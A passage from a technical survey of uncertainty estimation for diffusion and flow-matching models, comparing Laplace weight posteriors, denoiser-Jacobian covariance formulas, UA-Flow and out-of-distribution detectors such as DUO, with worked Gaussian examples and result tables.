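Generative uncertainty, the method of Jazbec and colleagues, does not change the sampler. It regenerates each image five times from the same noise, drawing new last-layer weights for each run. It shares BayesDiff's diagonal last-layer posterior but differs in how it uses the weights and compares the images.

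The comparison takes place in the feature space of CLIP, the image and text model mentioned earlier. CLIP turns each of the six images into a list of numbers that describe its content. If v_j is the variance of feature j across the images, the score is the entropy of a Gaussian with those variances:

u = ½ Σ_j ln(2πe (v_j + s²))

The small constant s, such as 0.001, keeps the logarithm finite when the images agree. Moving a blade of grass changes many pixels but far fewer features than turning a dog into an unrecognisable shape does.

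In the main test, Jazbec and colleagues generated 12,000 ImageNet images from random class labels and kept 10,000. They measured FID, precision (which reflects image quality) and recall (which reflects variety), the last two in per cent. The realism score in the table measures how close a generated image lies to a reference set of real images in another network's feature space, and it uses no posterior.

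| Selection | FID, ADM | Precision, ADM | Recall, ADM | FID, UViT | Precision, UViT | Recall, UViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.31 | 58.9 | 70.7 | 9.46 | 60.9 | 73.8 |
| BayesDiff | 11.20 | 58.8 | 70.6 | 9.16 | 61.8 | 73.7 |
| Generative uncertainty | 10.14 | 61.3 | 69.6 | 7.89 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Realism score | 9.76 | 68.0 | 66.3 | 8.24 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Generative uncertainty and realism | 9.54 | 66.4 | 67.0 | 7.60 | 68.3 | 69.8 |

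Generative uncertainty clearly outperforms BayesDiff on both models, but recall falls by one to two points. Some classes have higher average uncertainty than others, so filtering removes more of their images and changes the mix of classes. A user who needs every class could rank images within each class. In Jazbec and colleagues' examples of black swans and Tibetan terriers, the images with low uncertainty look better than those with high uncertainty.

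Selecting images by realism score gives much higher precision than selecting by the Laplace score on both models, and a better FID on ADM, though it loses more variety. The two scores correlate only weakly (about −0.27), and adding their rankings gives a better FID than either alone, so the Laplace score seems to capture something that distance from real images misses. Selecting by the model's own likelihood does worse than random selection on ADM, with an FID of 11.86, because it favours simple images with plain backgrounds.

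The method also works on a latent flow-matching model, where the same filter lowers FID from 11.80 to 10.48 and raises precision from 61.0 to 64.7.

Five regenerations of 50 steps each add 250 denoiser evaluations to the 50 for the original image. Jazbec and colleagues cut the added evaluations to 25 by regenerating each image only once, in 25 steps. On ADM, this gives an FID of 10.36 and keeps about four-fifths of the five-regeneration version's improvement over random selection. A single alternative set of weights is nearly enough, so a useful score seems to require only a rough idea of how easily an image changes, not an accurate picture of the posterior.

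All of these tests use ImageNet classes from the training data. They are evidence that the score can be used to find poor samples, but they don't test whether it would be high for a condition absent from that data.

### Deciding where to measure next

*Active Learning for Channel Knowledge Map Construction via Bayesian Inference Diffusion Models* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a latent diffusion model with a detailed condition. The model reconstructs maps of radio signal strength for simulated city areas, and its condition contains the buildings, the transmitter, any vehicles and a limited number of signal measurements. The aim is to choose the most useful places for further measurements.

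Zhu and colleagues choose half of the measurement sites at random and condition the model on the measurements from those sites. They then fix the starting noise, draw 16 sets of last-layer weights, and run a five-step DDIM sampler with each set. The variance of the 16 maps at each location indicates how useful a measurement there might be. They choose the remaining sites at random, favoring locations with higher variance, and keep a minimum distance between sites to prevent clustering.

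They also derive the variance without rerunning the sampler. This version tracks the Jacobian of the map with respect to the last layer's weights from step to step, including how the denoiser responds to a changed state. It therefore keeps the same weight error throughout the run, as the full recursion in the section on denoising steps requires. It takes 1.25 seconds and 13.5 gigabytes of memory, while the 16 reruns take 0.77 seconds and 6.8 gigabytes.

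Compared with random sites, the Jacobian version lowers the normalised squared error by 9 per cent with 500 measurements and by 12 to 14 per cent with 1,000 to 2,000. The reruns lower it by 6 to 11 per cent. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the covariance matrix, which is full in the Jacobian version but diagonal in the reruns.

Part of the gain may come simply from avoiding buildings, where the signal is always zero in these data and measurements are wasted. Random sites sometimes fall inside buildings, but new sites chosen with the variance map almost never do. Avoiding buildings and spacing out the sites might achieve some of the improvement without any posterior.

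The "epistemic" variance is useful for choosing measurements but is weaker evidence of what the model never learned. A new measurement changes the condition without retraining the model. It mainly reduces aleatoric uncertainty, as this report uses the term, because fewer maps then fit the measurements. The variance is highest at building edges and in deep radio shadow, where the condition leaves the most room for different answers. When the starting noise is fixed, a slight change in the weights can switch an ambiguous output from one answer to another.

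### FLARE and weights from every layer

Gupta and colleagues object to restricting the distribution to the last layer. Their method, FLARE (Fisher–Laplace Randomized Estimator), randomly picks m of the network's p weights from all layers. It keeps only the rows and columns of the Gauss–Newton matrix that belong to those weights, adds damping, and inverts this much smaller matrix. At each reverse step, it computes how strongly the selected weights affect the predicted noise, then accumulates the variances with the recursion discussed earlier, which ignores correlations between errors at different steps.

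They support the random choice with a theorem from randomised linear algebra. For one step, the relative error in the total variance is at most a quantity that grows as

κ √(pγμ / (mδ))

Here κ measures how unevenly the training data constrain different directions, μ is large if a few weights carry most of the information, γ measures how well the current step's Jacobian aligns with those from training, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Using four times as many weights halves the bound.

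The theorem offers little assurance in practice because it requires the subset to contain at least as many weights as the training set has output values. One of the paper's datasets has 8,000 sequences of 80 numbers, or 640,000 values, while the whole network has 72,496 weights. The constant γ also appears to be in the wrong place. The theorem assumes that the alignment is at least γ, and an alignment that meets this condition also meets it for any smaller γ. The error bound would then vanish as γ shrinks towards zero, which cannot be right.

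The experiments are more persuasive. On the nine-cluster grid, FLARE assigns high uncertainty to the stray points between clusters, and a fixed threshold removes them. A last-layer version of FLARE gives those points even lower uncertainty scores than BayesDiff does. This comparison is visual, but the time-series tests include numerical results.

For each time-series dataset, Gupta and colleagues kept the least uncertain samples (half of the sine waves, for example) and trained a discriminator to tell them from real training data. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They report gap closure, the share of the discriminator's advantage over guessing that filtering removes. If accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.55, the advantage falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and the gap closure is 75 per cent. The printed formula has the opposite sign, but the results follow this definition. A negative value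 means that filtering made the samples easier to recognise as generated.

| Method | Sine waves | Rising frequency | Damped waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesDiff | 13.4% | 41.7% | 10.4% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 47.2% | 59.1% | −18.8% |
| FLARE | 93.1% | 74.3% | 85.0% |

For damped waves, the preprint reports 85.0 per cent for FLARE in its table but 76.2 per cent in its text. FLARE is well ahead either way. The last-layer version beats BayesDiff on two of the three datasets, which suggests that leaving out sampler noise helps even without weights from the other layers.

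All these tests are small and synthetic, and none of the models takes a condition, so the tests cannot show whether FLARE would detect an unfamiliar condition. A discriminator can also have an accuracy of 0.5 because it is too weak to find real differences. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested FLARE on images and that the curvature of very large models is still demanding to approximate.

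### Molecules and the value of the curvature

*Uncertainty Estimation for Molecular Diffusion Models* (Seij, Naesseth and colleagues, 2026) applies a Laplace posterior to EDM and GeoLDM, two of the pretrained molecule generators described earlier. The original weights generate the molecule as usual. At selected steps, the method also evaluates the denoiser on the current state with several draws of the final layers' weights, without regenerating the molecule or propagating a variance. The score is the variance of the predicted noise across these draws, averaged over steps, atoms and features. The method uses only the last tenth of the process, because earlier steps add little or nothing.

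On the small molecules of QM9, higher uncertainty correlates with lower stability, with a rank correlation of −0.28 for EDM and −0.33 for GeoLDM. The models' own likelihood correlates more weakly with stability, at −0.15 and −0.17. When Seij and colleagues generated 20,000 molecules with EDM and kept the 10,000 least uncertain, molecular stability rose by about 10 per cent and validity by about 5 per cent, while uniqueness fell by about 1 per cent. They found no meaningful improvement from the same filter on the larger molecules of GEOM-Drugs, and did not establish why.

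Seij and colleagues also ran a control that is relevant to every method in this section. They replaced the Laplace covariance with random noise of the same size for every weight, which uses no information about the training data. For EDM, the correlation with molecular stability changed only from −0.284 to −0.269, and the correlation with validity strengthened slightly, from −0.212 to −0.216. They conclude that their score is closer to a measure of sensitivity than to Bayesian epistemic uncertainty.

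The arithmetic of a linear layer makes this less surprising. If every weight has independent noise of variance s², the variance of each output is

s² (f₁² + f₂² + … )

so the score measures only how strongly the layer's inputs are active. The training data play no direct part in it. The Laplace covariance itself can come close to this case. Seij and colleagues set the damping to 1, and if the curvature from the data is well below 1 for most weights, then (G + λI)⁻¹ is almost the same as plain noise.

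Jazbec and colleagues use the same setting for images and do not report this control, so the same doubt applies to their score. If the score measured sensitivity, the gains from filtering would remain. But there would be no basis for arguing that a high score reflects too little training data, which is the main reason to expect the score to flag an unfamiliar condition.

### Which choices matter

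Zhu and colleagues justify their use of the last layer by citing earlier work that, in their account, showed its uncertainty estimates to be equivalent to those of the whole network. That cannot hold in general. With the same curvature and damping, treating fewer weights as uncertain can lower the variance of a prediction at one step but never raise it, because it rules out some of the possible changes. The two agree only if the other weights add nothing. (Gupta and colleagues report that the variance shrinks as they include more weights. This is the opposite of what the argument implies, so perhaps the damping differed between their runs.)

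Leaving out weights distorts a ranking of samples only if the missing share of the variance differs between samples, and there is some evidence that it does. On the waves of rising frequency, FLARE did better with 4,412 weights from the whole network than a method using the last layer's 10,320 weights, so its advantage did not come from using more weights. Wan and colleagues got better molecules with dropout than with a last-layer Laplace approximation, although the two methods differ in more than the choice of layers. The evidence favours using weights from the whole network, but none of these studies compares the two choices on a large image model, where the last layer already gives useful results.

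On natural images, features work better than pixels. When Jazbec and colleagues replaced the CLIP features in their method with pixels, the score mostly picked out cluttered backgrounds, as BayesDiff had. They judged this from the images and report no FID for the pixel version. Features are not always an option, because they depend on an encoder trained on suitable data. CLIP features might not capture a small tumour that a radiologist would notice at once. A single score per image also cannot show where on a scan the problem lies, or where to take the next radio measurement.

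The same pixel test kept one set of weights for each run, rather than redrawing them at every step, and still produced a ranking much like BayesDiff's. Most of the improvement on ImageNet therefore seems to come from the features. Seij and colleagues also get a useful ranking on small molecules without carrying weight errors forward at all.

The choice matters more for the size of an error bar. As the one-dimensional example showed, redrawing the weights at every step can make the error bar far too small. Keeping one set of weights is also simpler, since it needs only an ordinary sampler and a stored copy of the noise. Even with one set, the width of the error bar depends on the damping, the assumed noise and the number of noisy states in the curvature sum.

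## Reading uncertainty from a single model's denoising

Ensembles and weight posteriors both need more than one set of weights, but a single trained denoiser might be enough to estimate uncertainty. It predicts the average of the clean samples that fit a noisy one, and it can do this well only if it has learned which clean samples are plausible. If a small change in the noisy sample moves the average a lot, the plausible clean samples must be far apart. Measuring this sensitivity requires no retraining and often no training data.

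### From the slope of the denoiser to a spread

Papers on this subject usually write a noisy sample as x_t = α_t x_0 + β_t ε. Here α_t and β_t are the weights on the clean sample and the noise, not the step coefficients used earlier. If D(x_t, t) is the ideal denoiser's estimate of the clean sample, then

Cov[x_0 | x_t] = (β_t²/α_t) · ∂D/∂x_t

The left side is the posterior covariance, the spread of clean samples compatible with x_t. The right side is the denoiser's Jacobian times a known constant. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar images, traces the identity to Koichi Miyasawa's 1961 work.

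This relation holds because Bayes' rule weights each clean sample x_0 that could have produced x_t in proportion to its prior probability times exp(−‖x_t − α_t x_0‖²/(2β_t²)). If x_t moves slightly to the right, samples further to the right gain weight and the others lose it. The further apart the samples are, the more this shifts their weighted average. Differentiating that average with respect to x_t gives exactly α_t/β_t² times the covariance.

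Suppose x_0 follows a standard Gaussian, N(0,1), and α_t² + β_t² = 1. The ideal denoiser is D = α_t x_t, which has slope α_t, so the identity gives a posterior variance of β_t². Bayes' rule confirms this directly, because 1/(1 + α_t²/β_t²) = β_t². When signal and noise have equal weight, half of the original variance remains.

The identity also holds when a condition allows two answers, −1 and +1. The ideal denoiser is then D = tanh(α_t x_t/β_t²), and the posterior variance is 1 − D². The variance is 1 when the state is halfway between the answers, and close to 0 once the state has clearly moved towards one of them.

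None of this measures uncertainty about the model. The earlier model generates N(m + δ, 1) when the truth is N(m, 1). Its denoiser, α_t x_t + β_t²(m + δ), has slope α_t whatever δ is, so the identity gives a variance of β_t² whether the model is perfect or badly wrong. For a trained network, the identity gives at best the spread that the model's distribution implies, which is correct only if the model has learned the true distribution.

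The result also depends on when one measures it. At the start of generation, the state is almost pure noise, so a conditional model's posterior covariance reflects the full range of outputs the model can generate for the condition. This is one model's contribution to the aleatoric term in the law of total variance. Later, the covariance reflects only the variation that remains possible given the current state, and it falls to zero at the end.

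### Varying the noise and watching the prediction

*Diffusion Model Guided Sampling with Pixel-Wise Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (De Vita and Belagiannis, 2024) estimates uncertainty at each pixel without computing a Jacobian. At a chosen reverse step, the method estimates the clean image, adds fresh noise to it five times at the current level, and runs the denoiser on each noisy copy. The uncertainty map is the variance of the noise predictions at each pixel. An image's score is the sum of these variances over all pixels and four late steps (45 to 48 of 50). This takes 20 extra denoiser evaluations, compared with about 130 for BayesDiff.

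To test the score, they generated 60,000 images and used it to select 50,000. For ADM at 128 × 128, the selected images had an FID of 7.88, compared with 8.21 for a random selection. In the other five comparisons, selecting by score lowered FID by 0.1 or less.

The unusual part of this test is that De Vita and Belagiannis describe keeping the images with the *highest* uncertainty. A Gaussian example suggests why that could work. If the clean data have variance s², the variance of the noise predictions is

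β_t⁴ / (α_t² s² + β_t²)²

With equal weights on signal and noise, this is 0.25 for s² = 1 and about 0.98 for s² = 0.01, so the score is higher when the clean sample is almost certain. If the clean sample is known, the denoiser can compute the noise exactly, and its noise prediction changes as much as the noise does. When many clean samples are possible, the denoiser attributes part of each change to the image, so its noise prediction changes less.

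A high score does not reliably indicate certainty, because the score can also be high when a state lies between two distinct answers. In another test, De Vita and Belagiannis added noise to real images up to the halfway point and denoised them. Leaving out the pixels with the highest scores removed more of the error than leaving out random pixels, so higher scores tended to mark larger errors, as expected of an uncertainty score.

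Han, Lao Beyer and Karaman (2026), in *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance*, adapted the score to flow matching and found the reverse direction. On patches of generated ImageNet pictures, the score's rank correlation with distance from real images was −0.47, and filtering out high scores did not consistently improve the pictures. Because the direction can reverse, it needs to be checked before the score is used.

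### UA-Flow, a network that predicts its own error

Han and colleagues' method, UA-Flow, requires some extra training. It gives a flow-matching network a second output, a variance σ² for every value of the velocity. They intend the variance to measure the gap between the learned average velocity and the true average, not the spread of the data.

Ordinary training cannot separate the network's error from the spread of the targets, because each target is the velocity towards one data sample. Suppose half of the lines through a point have velocity −1 and half have +1, so the true average is 0. A network that predicts 0.1 has an average squared error of 1.01, but only 0.01 of this comes from the prediction being wrong. UA-Flow corrects the squared error by adding the square of the true average velocity and subtracting the square of the target. In the example the correction is −1, which leaves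 an average of 0.01.

The true average is unknown in practice, so Han and colleagues estimate it from the other training examples in the same batch. In the first tenth of generation, where the correction matters most, a batch of 1,024 recovers 78 per cent of the value they get from 65,536 examples, and a batch of two recovers 17 per cent. After the first fifth, even 65,536 examples give almost no correction, because a single training image accounts for nearly all the weight.

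That is a weakness, because it treats the training set as if it contained every possible image. Many images outside the training set could fit the same noisy state, and a good generator should be able to produce them. For most of the path, the variance output therefore probably learns something close to the ordinary squared error, which includes real ambiguity. In an ablation, filtering kept most of its benefit without the correction, which is consistent with this reading.

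To get the uncertainty of a finished sample, UA-Flow carries the variance through the flow:

Var(x_{t+Δt}) ≈ Var(x_t) + (σ_t Δt)² + 2Δt · J_t · Var(x_t)

J_t is the diagonal of the velocity's Jacobian, so the formula includes part of the network's response to a changed state. But like BayesDiff, it treats the velocity error at each step as a new random draw, so the size of the score depends partly on the number of solver steps. If σ is constant and J_t is zero, N steps give a total variance of σ²/N, and doubling N halves the reported uncertainty. A velocity error that persisted along the path would instead give σ² for any N.

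UA-Flow's uncertainty ranks images fairly well. Han and colleagues generated 100,000 ImageNet pictures at 256 × 256 and discarded up to half of them, starting with the most uncertain. FID and precision improved but recall fell, so filtering traded variety for quality, as it did with the Laplace scores. On CIFAR-10, however, filtering made FID worse. Across patches of the ImageNet pictures, UA-Flow's uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.54 with distance from real images, compared with 0.18 for BayesDiff. UA-Flow adds about a quarter to the computation needed for generation, while the method of Jazbec and colleagues brings the total to nearly seven times that of generation alone.

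Filtering out uncertain attempts can discard many that would have succeeded. In a small experiment on the Push-T task, where a robot has to push a T-shaped block into place, the policy succeeded in 62.7 per cent of 1,000 attempts. Stopping every attempt whose uncertainty exceeded a strict threshold raised the success rate among the rest to 91.0 per cent, but excluded 87.8 per cent of attempts. These figures imply that about 59 per cent of the excluded attempts would have succeeded. A looser threshold excluded 29.2 per cent of attempts and raised the success rate only to 66.8 per cent.

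### A closed formula for flow matching

Lv, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty in a Single Pass*, go back to the posterior covariance and compute it from an ordinary flow-matching network without retraining. In flow matching along straight lines, the weight on the clean sample is t and the weight on the noise is 1 − t. The network's velocity v gives the estimate of the clean sample as x_t + (1 − t)v. Putting these into the identity gives

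Cov[clean sample | x_t] = ((1 − t)²/t) · (I + (1 − t) ∂v/∂x_t)

For N(0,1) data at t = 0.5, the ideal velocity is zero everywhere, so the formula gives 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, which is correct.

An image has too many pixels for anyone to compute the whole Jacobian, but an uncertainty map needs only its diagonal. Lv and colleagues multiply the Jacobian by a vector of random +1s and −1s, then multiply the result by the same vector, entry by entry. When they average the results over many such vectors, the off-diagonal terms cancel and the diagonal remains. They use 64 vectors, which takes about 9 seconds per sample.

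A test on CIFAR-10 added noise to real images, reconstructed them, and compared the formula's uncertainty with the actual error. Across images, the rank correlation rose from 0.68 at t = 0.3 to 0.97 at t = 0.9, compared with only 0.38 and 0.42 for an ensemble of five models. Across pixels, the correlation was much weaker, peaking at about 0.41. A test on brain scans compared the most uncertain tenth of the pixels inside tumours with the true outlines. The formula and dropout did about equally well, with boundary scores of 0.672 and 0.674 out of 1.

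Theory predicts the strong correlation across images, because an ideal denoiser's expected squared error equals the posterior variance. The two should therefore match closely for a well-trained network on familiar images. The ensemble measures disagreement between models, so its lower figure does not mean that it measures that disagreement poorly. A test of epistemic uncertainty would need images on which the network is wrong for reasons other than noise.

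Lv and colleagues also apply the formula to one-step generators, which turn noise into a finished image in a single evaluation. They evaluate it at t = 0.01, near the starting noise, and describe the result as the uncertainty of the generated image. But the starting noise contains almost no information about which clean image it was paired with in training. They note that the ideal result tends to the covariance of the whole data distribution as t goes to zero. An ideal unconditional model would therefore give nearly every sample the same score, regardless of its quality.

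The variance estimate is also sensitive to numerical error at small t. At t = 0.01 the factor in front of the bracket is about 98, so an error of 0.01 in one diagonal entry of the Jacobian changes the estimate by about 1. Trained networks can even give negative variances at small t, and Lv and colleagues set a negative total to zero. Their CIFAR-10 accuracy tests use values of t from 0.3 to 0.9, where these problems are much smaller. With a conditional model, the same calculation might show with little compute how ambiguous a condition is, but Lv and colleagues trained only unconditional models.

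### Why unfamiliar images can be easier to denoise

A single denoiser can also be used to check whether an existing image resembles the training data. The simplest method adds noise to the image, removes it with an unconditional diffusion model, and measures the squared difference between the result and the original. One would expect a model trained on faces to reconstruct faces well and other images badly.

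Javid and colleagues show why this can fail even with a perfect denoiser. Let p be the distribution of the training data and q the distribution of the unfamiliar data, with ideal denoisers D_p and D_q. Write V_p and V_q for the average posterior variance of each, summed over all dimensions. When D_p reconstructs both kinds of data, the difference in expected error is

error on q − error on p = (V_q − V_p) + E‖D_q(x_t) − D_p(x_t)‖²

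The term V_q − V_p compares how hard the two kinds of data are to denoise, each with its own ideal denoiser. It is negative if the unfamiliar data are easier. The penalty for using the wrong denoiser is the squared distance between the two denoisers. This is called the score mismatch because it is proportional to the squared difference between the scores, which are the gradients of the two log-densities. The penalty is never negative, but it may be too small to offset a negative V_q − V_p.

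Suppose the training data follow N(0,1), the unfamiliar data follow N(0,0.01), and α_t² = β_t² = 0.5. The denoiser for the training data returns α_t x_t, and its expected squared error on those data is 0.50. On the unfamiliar data, the error is 0.5x_0 − 0.5ε, so its expected square is 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.25, or about 0.25. The unfamiliar data therefore look safer than the training data, because their expected squared error is about half as large.

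In the decomposition, V_q is about 0.01 and V_p is 0.50, so the unfamiliar data are easier to denoise by 0.49. The score mismatch of 0.24 offsets only about half of that. The unfamiliar values all lie close to zero, and a denoiser trained on more varied data pulls its estimates towards zero anyway. A photograph of a plain wall could be easy to denoise for the same reason.

Javid and colleagues measured both terms with networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, using SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, as the unfamiliar data. The house numbers were easier to denoise, and the mismatch offset only 18 to 51 per cent of this advantage. Plain squared error was therefore lower on average for the unfamiliar images, which would wrongly mark them as the more familiar ones.

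Reconstruction can still work here. DDPM-OOD, an earlier detector that uses denoising errors across noise levels, reaches AUROCs of 0.944 and 0.870 on the same two pairs in Javid and colleagues' own comparison. The inversion is a good reason to distrust a single squared error, but not reconstruction in general.

### Adding sensitivity to the reconstruction error

The posterior covariance can help in some of these cases. Suppose the training data are −1 and +1, and the unfamiliar value is 0. With equal weights on signal and noise, the denoiser often guesses somewhere in the middle, so the expected reconstruction error is again lower for the unfamiliar value (about 0.39) than for the training data (about 0.45). But the average posterior variance is higher for the unfamiliar value (about 0.61) than for the training data (about 0.45), because a state near the middle could have come from either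 training value. With much less noise (α_t² = 0.9), the reconstruction errors are about 0.75 for the unfamiliar value and below 0.01 for the training data, which is the right order. Javid and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the training data lie on two parallel sheets and the unfamiliar data lie halfway between them.

It does not help in the N(0,1) example. That denoiser has the same slope everywhere, so the posterior variance is 0.50 for both kinds of data.

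Javid and colleagues' detector, DUO, combines the reconstruction error with a related sensitivity score measured inside the network. They add noise to the test image, then push the noisy image a small distance forwards and backwards in each of 32 random directions and record how much the values in one intermediate layer change. The sensitivity score is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of the covariance of these changes. DUO uses 197 denoiser evaluations, and 192 of them go to this score, with two evaluations for each of the 32 directions at three noise levels.

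They measure an intermediate layer because later layers can cancel a useful response. When the unfamiliar images were house numbers, sensitivity at the best intermediate layers was higher for them than for training images, while sensitivity at the output was about the same or lower. But the link to posterior covariance is looser here, because the identity applies to the output of an ideal denoiser, not to a hidden layer.

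The detector requires no examples of unfamiliar images. Javid and colleagues rotate and flip some familiar images and choose the layer whose sensitivity best separates the altered images from the originals. They choose the noise levels at which the score varies least among familiar images. They then rescale both scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on familiar images and take a weighted average.

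Combining the scores helps most when both rise on unfamiliar images but otherwise vary independently. If each rises by one standard deviation and they are uncorrelated, their equal-weight average rises by 1.41 of its own standard deviations. If the reconstruction score instead falls by half a standard deviation, the average rises by only 0.35, which is worse than using sensitivity alone. The choice of weight therefore matters, and testing on familiar images alone cannot show when the reconstruction score falls on unfamiliar ones.

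### Other properties of the same denoiser

Several other detectors use one diffusion model but measure different quantities. DiffPath moves the image towards noise along a DDIM path and examines the path's shape. EigenScore estimates the largest eigenvalues of the posterior covariance at the denoiser's output.

*GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) uses symmetry to compare a model's predictions. It flips, rotates or shifts a noisy image, denoises it, undoes the change, and compares the result with the prediction for the unchanged noisy image. If the training data look much the same after such changes, the two predictions should nearly agree on a familiar image, but they may differ on an unfamiliar one. The method needs only 16 evaluations and also maps where the predictions differ. It depends on the right symmetries, so it may work less well on images with a fixed orientation.

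Javid and colleagues compared these detectors on 12 pairs of datasets, with a separate diffusion model for each kind of training data. The table gives the AUROC on two of the pairs, the average over all 12, and the time per image. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against CelebA | Average of 12 pairs | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
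| DDPM-OOD | 0.944 | 0.496 | 0.817 | 3.62 |
| DiffPath | 0.729 | 0.887 | 0.784 | 0.29 |
| GEPC | 0.750 | 0.563 | 0.784 | 0.15 |
| EigenScore | 0.810 | 0.427 | 0.838 | 9.48 |
| DUO | 0.986 | 0.544 | 0.897 | 0.28 |

DUO has the best average and is more than 30 times faster than EigenScore. It also does well on larger images. With a model trained on 256 × 256 faces, its average AUROC for detecting animal faces and microscope images is 0.999, compared with 0.826 for GEPC. On ImageNet at 64 × 64, its average for detecting house numbers and textures is 0.882, compared with 0.732 for EigenScore.

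Some of the results behind the average are poor. DUO is barely better than guessing when the training data are CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar images are faces, although DiffPath does well on that pair. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, DUO's AUROC is only 0.657. No detector in the comparison is reliable on every pair.

The ranking also depends on the diffusion model. Rouzoumka and colleagues used a single model trained on faces for all their dataset pairs, and treated whichever dataset supplied the calibration images as familiar. Across nine pairs, the average AUROC was 0.918 for DiffPath, 0.908 for GEPC and 0.742 for DDPM-OOD. With this model, DDPM-OOD scored 0.390 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, compared with 0.944 in the table. A detector that works with one model may therefore tend to rate familiar images as more unusual than unfamiliar ones when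 used with another.

All these detectors score an input image, and none tests whether a conditional model has learned what to generate from a given condition. Applied to a finished lung reconstruction, a detector might flag an odd-looking image, but it would probably accept a clean image of a healthy lung from a patient with a tumour. Training a separate unconditional model on the rough reconstructions that serve as conditions, and applying DUO to those, might catch the metal implant. However, this would measure how common such a condition is, not whether the conditional model has learned to handle it. Detectors built for conditions take a more direct approach.

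### Denoising signals in language models

Some language models also generate by denoising, usually starting from masked text and working on many words at once over several steps. Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, tested whether signals from this process can identify unreliable answers, using four such models and eight datasets. Useful signals include the probability of each word when the model commits to it, the number of steps, and how much the intermediate texts differ in meaning from the final one. They score each signal by how much rejecting the most uncertain answers improves average quality, where 0 is no better than rejecting at random and 1 is rejecting in the best possible order. For the model LLaDA-1.5, the signal from word probabilities alone averages 0.33, compared with 0.36 for the best of the established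 methods that compare several complete answers. Multiplying this signal by the change in meaning comes close to the strongest of those methods with about a hundredth of their extra computing time. Signals from the intermediate texts are close to useless on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, because most of the models answer in one step and produce no intermediate texts. The signals predict poor answers but don't separate ambiguous questions from gaps in the model's knowledge.

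## Whether the spread of samples hides model ignorance

Under the law of total variance, all the spread within a single model counts as aleatoric. This is right only if the model has learned how its output depends on the condition. *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance* (Sharma, Shetty and colleagues, October 2026) describes how a flow-matching model that has not learned this dependence produces samples that spread too widely, even when the true answer is almost certain.

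Their simplest example is a curve that combines a slow wave with one ten times as fast. The condition is a position along the curve, the output is the height there, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1. From 128 noisy points, an ordinary regression network learned the slow wave and missed the fast one. The average output of a flow-matching model missed it too, but the model's samples filled a wide band around that average, and at some positions their distribution had two peaks. A user who saw only the samples would conclude that each position allowed many heights.

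Sharma and colleagues call the extra spread epistemic because it shrinks with more training or more data. It comes from how the model treats neighbouring conditions, unlike the widening that Wan and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating over the denoising steps.

### How smoothing mixes neighbouring answers

Neural networks tend to learn broad trends before fine detail, so a partly trained network gives similar velocities for similar conditions. Suppose two neighbouring conditions, A and B, each have one true answer, +1 for A and −1 for B. In flow matching along straight lines, the ideal velocity at position x and time t for a single answer a is (a − x)/(1 − t), which takes every starting point to a.

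Suppose the network smooths A's velocity by giving A's answer a weight of 75 per cent and B's answer 25 per cent. With these weights, the average of the two velocities is (0.5 − x)/(1 − t), which takes every sample to 0.5. The output would be wrong but have no spread, as in ordinary regression.

Sharma and colleagues argue that training produces a different average. The network learns the velocity at a state x from the training paths that pass near x, so each condition has more weight where its own paths are more common. Halfway through generation, the paths to +1 centre on 0.5 and the paths to −1 centre on −0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The weight on A's answer is 96 per cent at x = 0.5 but only 29 per cent at x = −0.5, so samples on the left tend to continue to −1. Throughout generation, this weighted average is exactly the ideal velocity for a distribution with 75 per cent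 of its outputs at +1 and 25 per cent at −1.

The model's mean output for A is then 0.5, so its squared bias is 0.25. The model's variance is 0.75, while the true variance is 0 because A has only one answer. All of that 0.75 would still count as aleatoric under the usual split.

### A lower limit on the extra spread

The main theorem of Sharma and colleagues relates the extra spread to the error in the mean. Write μ̂(c) for the model's mean output and μ*(c) for the true mean. Averaged over conditions,

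model variance ≥ true variance + (μ̂(c) − μ*(c))²

In the example, 0.75 is at least 0 + 0.25. If a model that smooths this way is badly wrong on average, it also produces a wide spread.

The proof depends on assumptions about the kernel, the set of weights that determines how much each neighbouring condition contributes. The kernel must be the same at every state and time, apart from the weighting by how often paths visit a state. Its weights cannot be negative. It must also be symmetric and positive semidefinite, which means that each condition's own answer has at least half the weight in the two-condition example. The table shows why this requirement matters.

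| Weight on the condition's own answer | Squared bias | Model variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 |

In the last row the model mostly gives the neighbour's answer, and its spread is too small for its error.

A fixed kernel is a good approximation while the paths of neighbouring conditions overlap. If the true answers contain little noise, the approximation is worst near the end of generation. In the example, the paths for A and B have centres 0.2 apart at t = 0.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.9. At t = 0.9 the centres are 1.8 apart and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the paths hardly overlap. The example is therefore an extreme case of the mechanism, and a real network could behave differently late in generation.

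Sharma and colleagues checked how much this matters by training networks on a simple curve for 1,000 to 5,000 steps, then fitting a fixed kernel to them. The kernel reproduced the learned velocities over much of the path but less well near t = 1. The final output distributions were still very similar, probably because the mismatch lasts only a short time.

The theorem also applies only to averages. Suppose the true answer is 1 at one condition and 0 at all its neighbours, and smoothing leaves a weight of 0.3 on that condition's own answer. The model's variance there is 0.21, but its squared bias is 0.49. The inequality can still hold on average because smoothing also adds variance at the neighbours, where it can exceed the squared bias. A tumour whose scan looks almost like that of healthy tissue could be such a condition, and the spread there would understate the error.

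### Three ways to smooth

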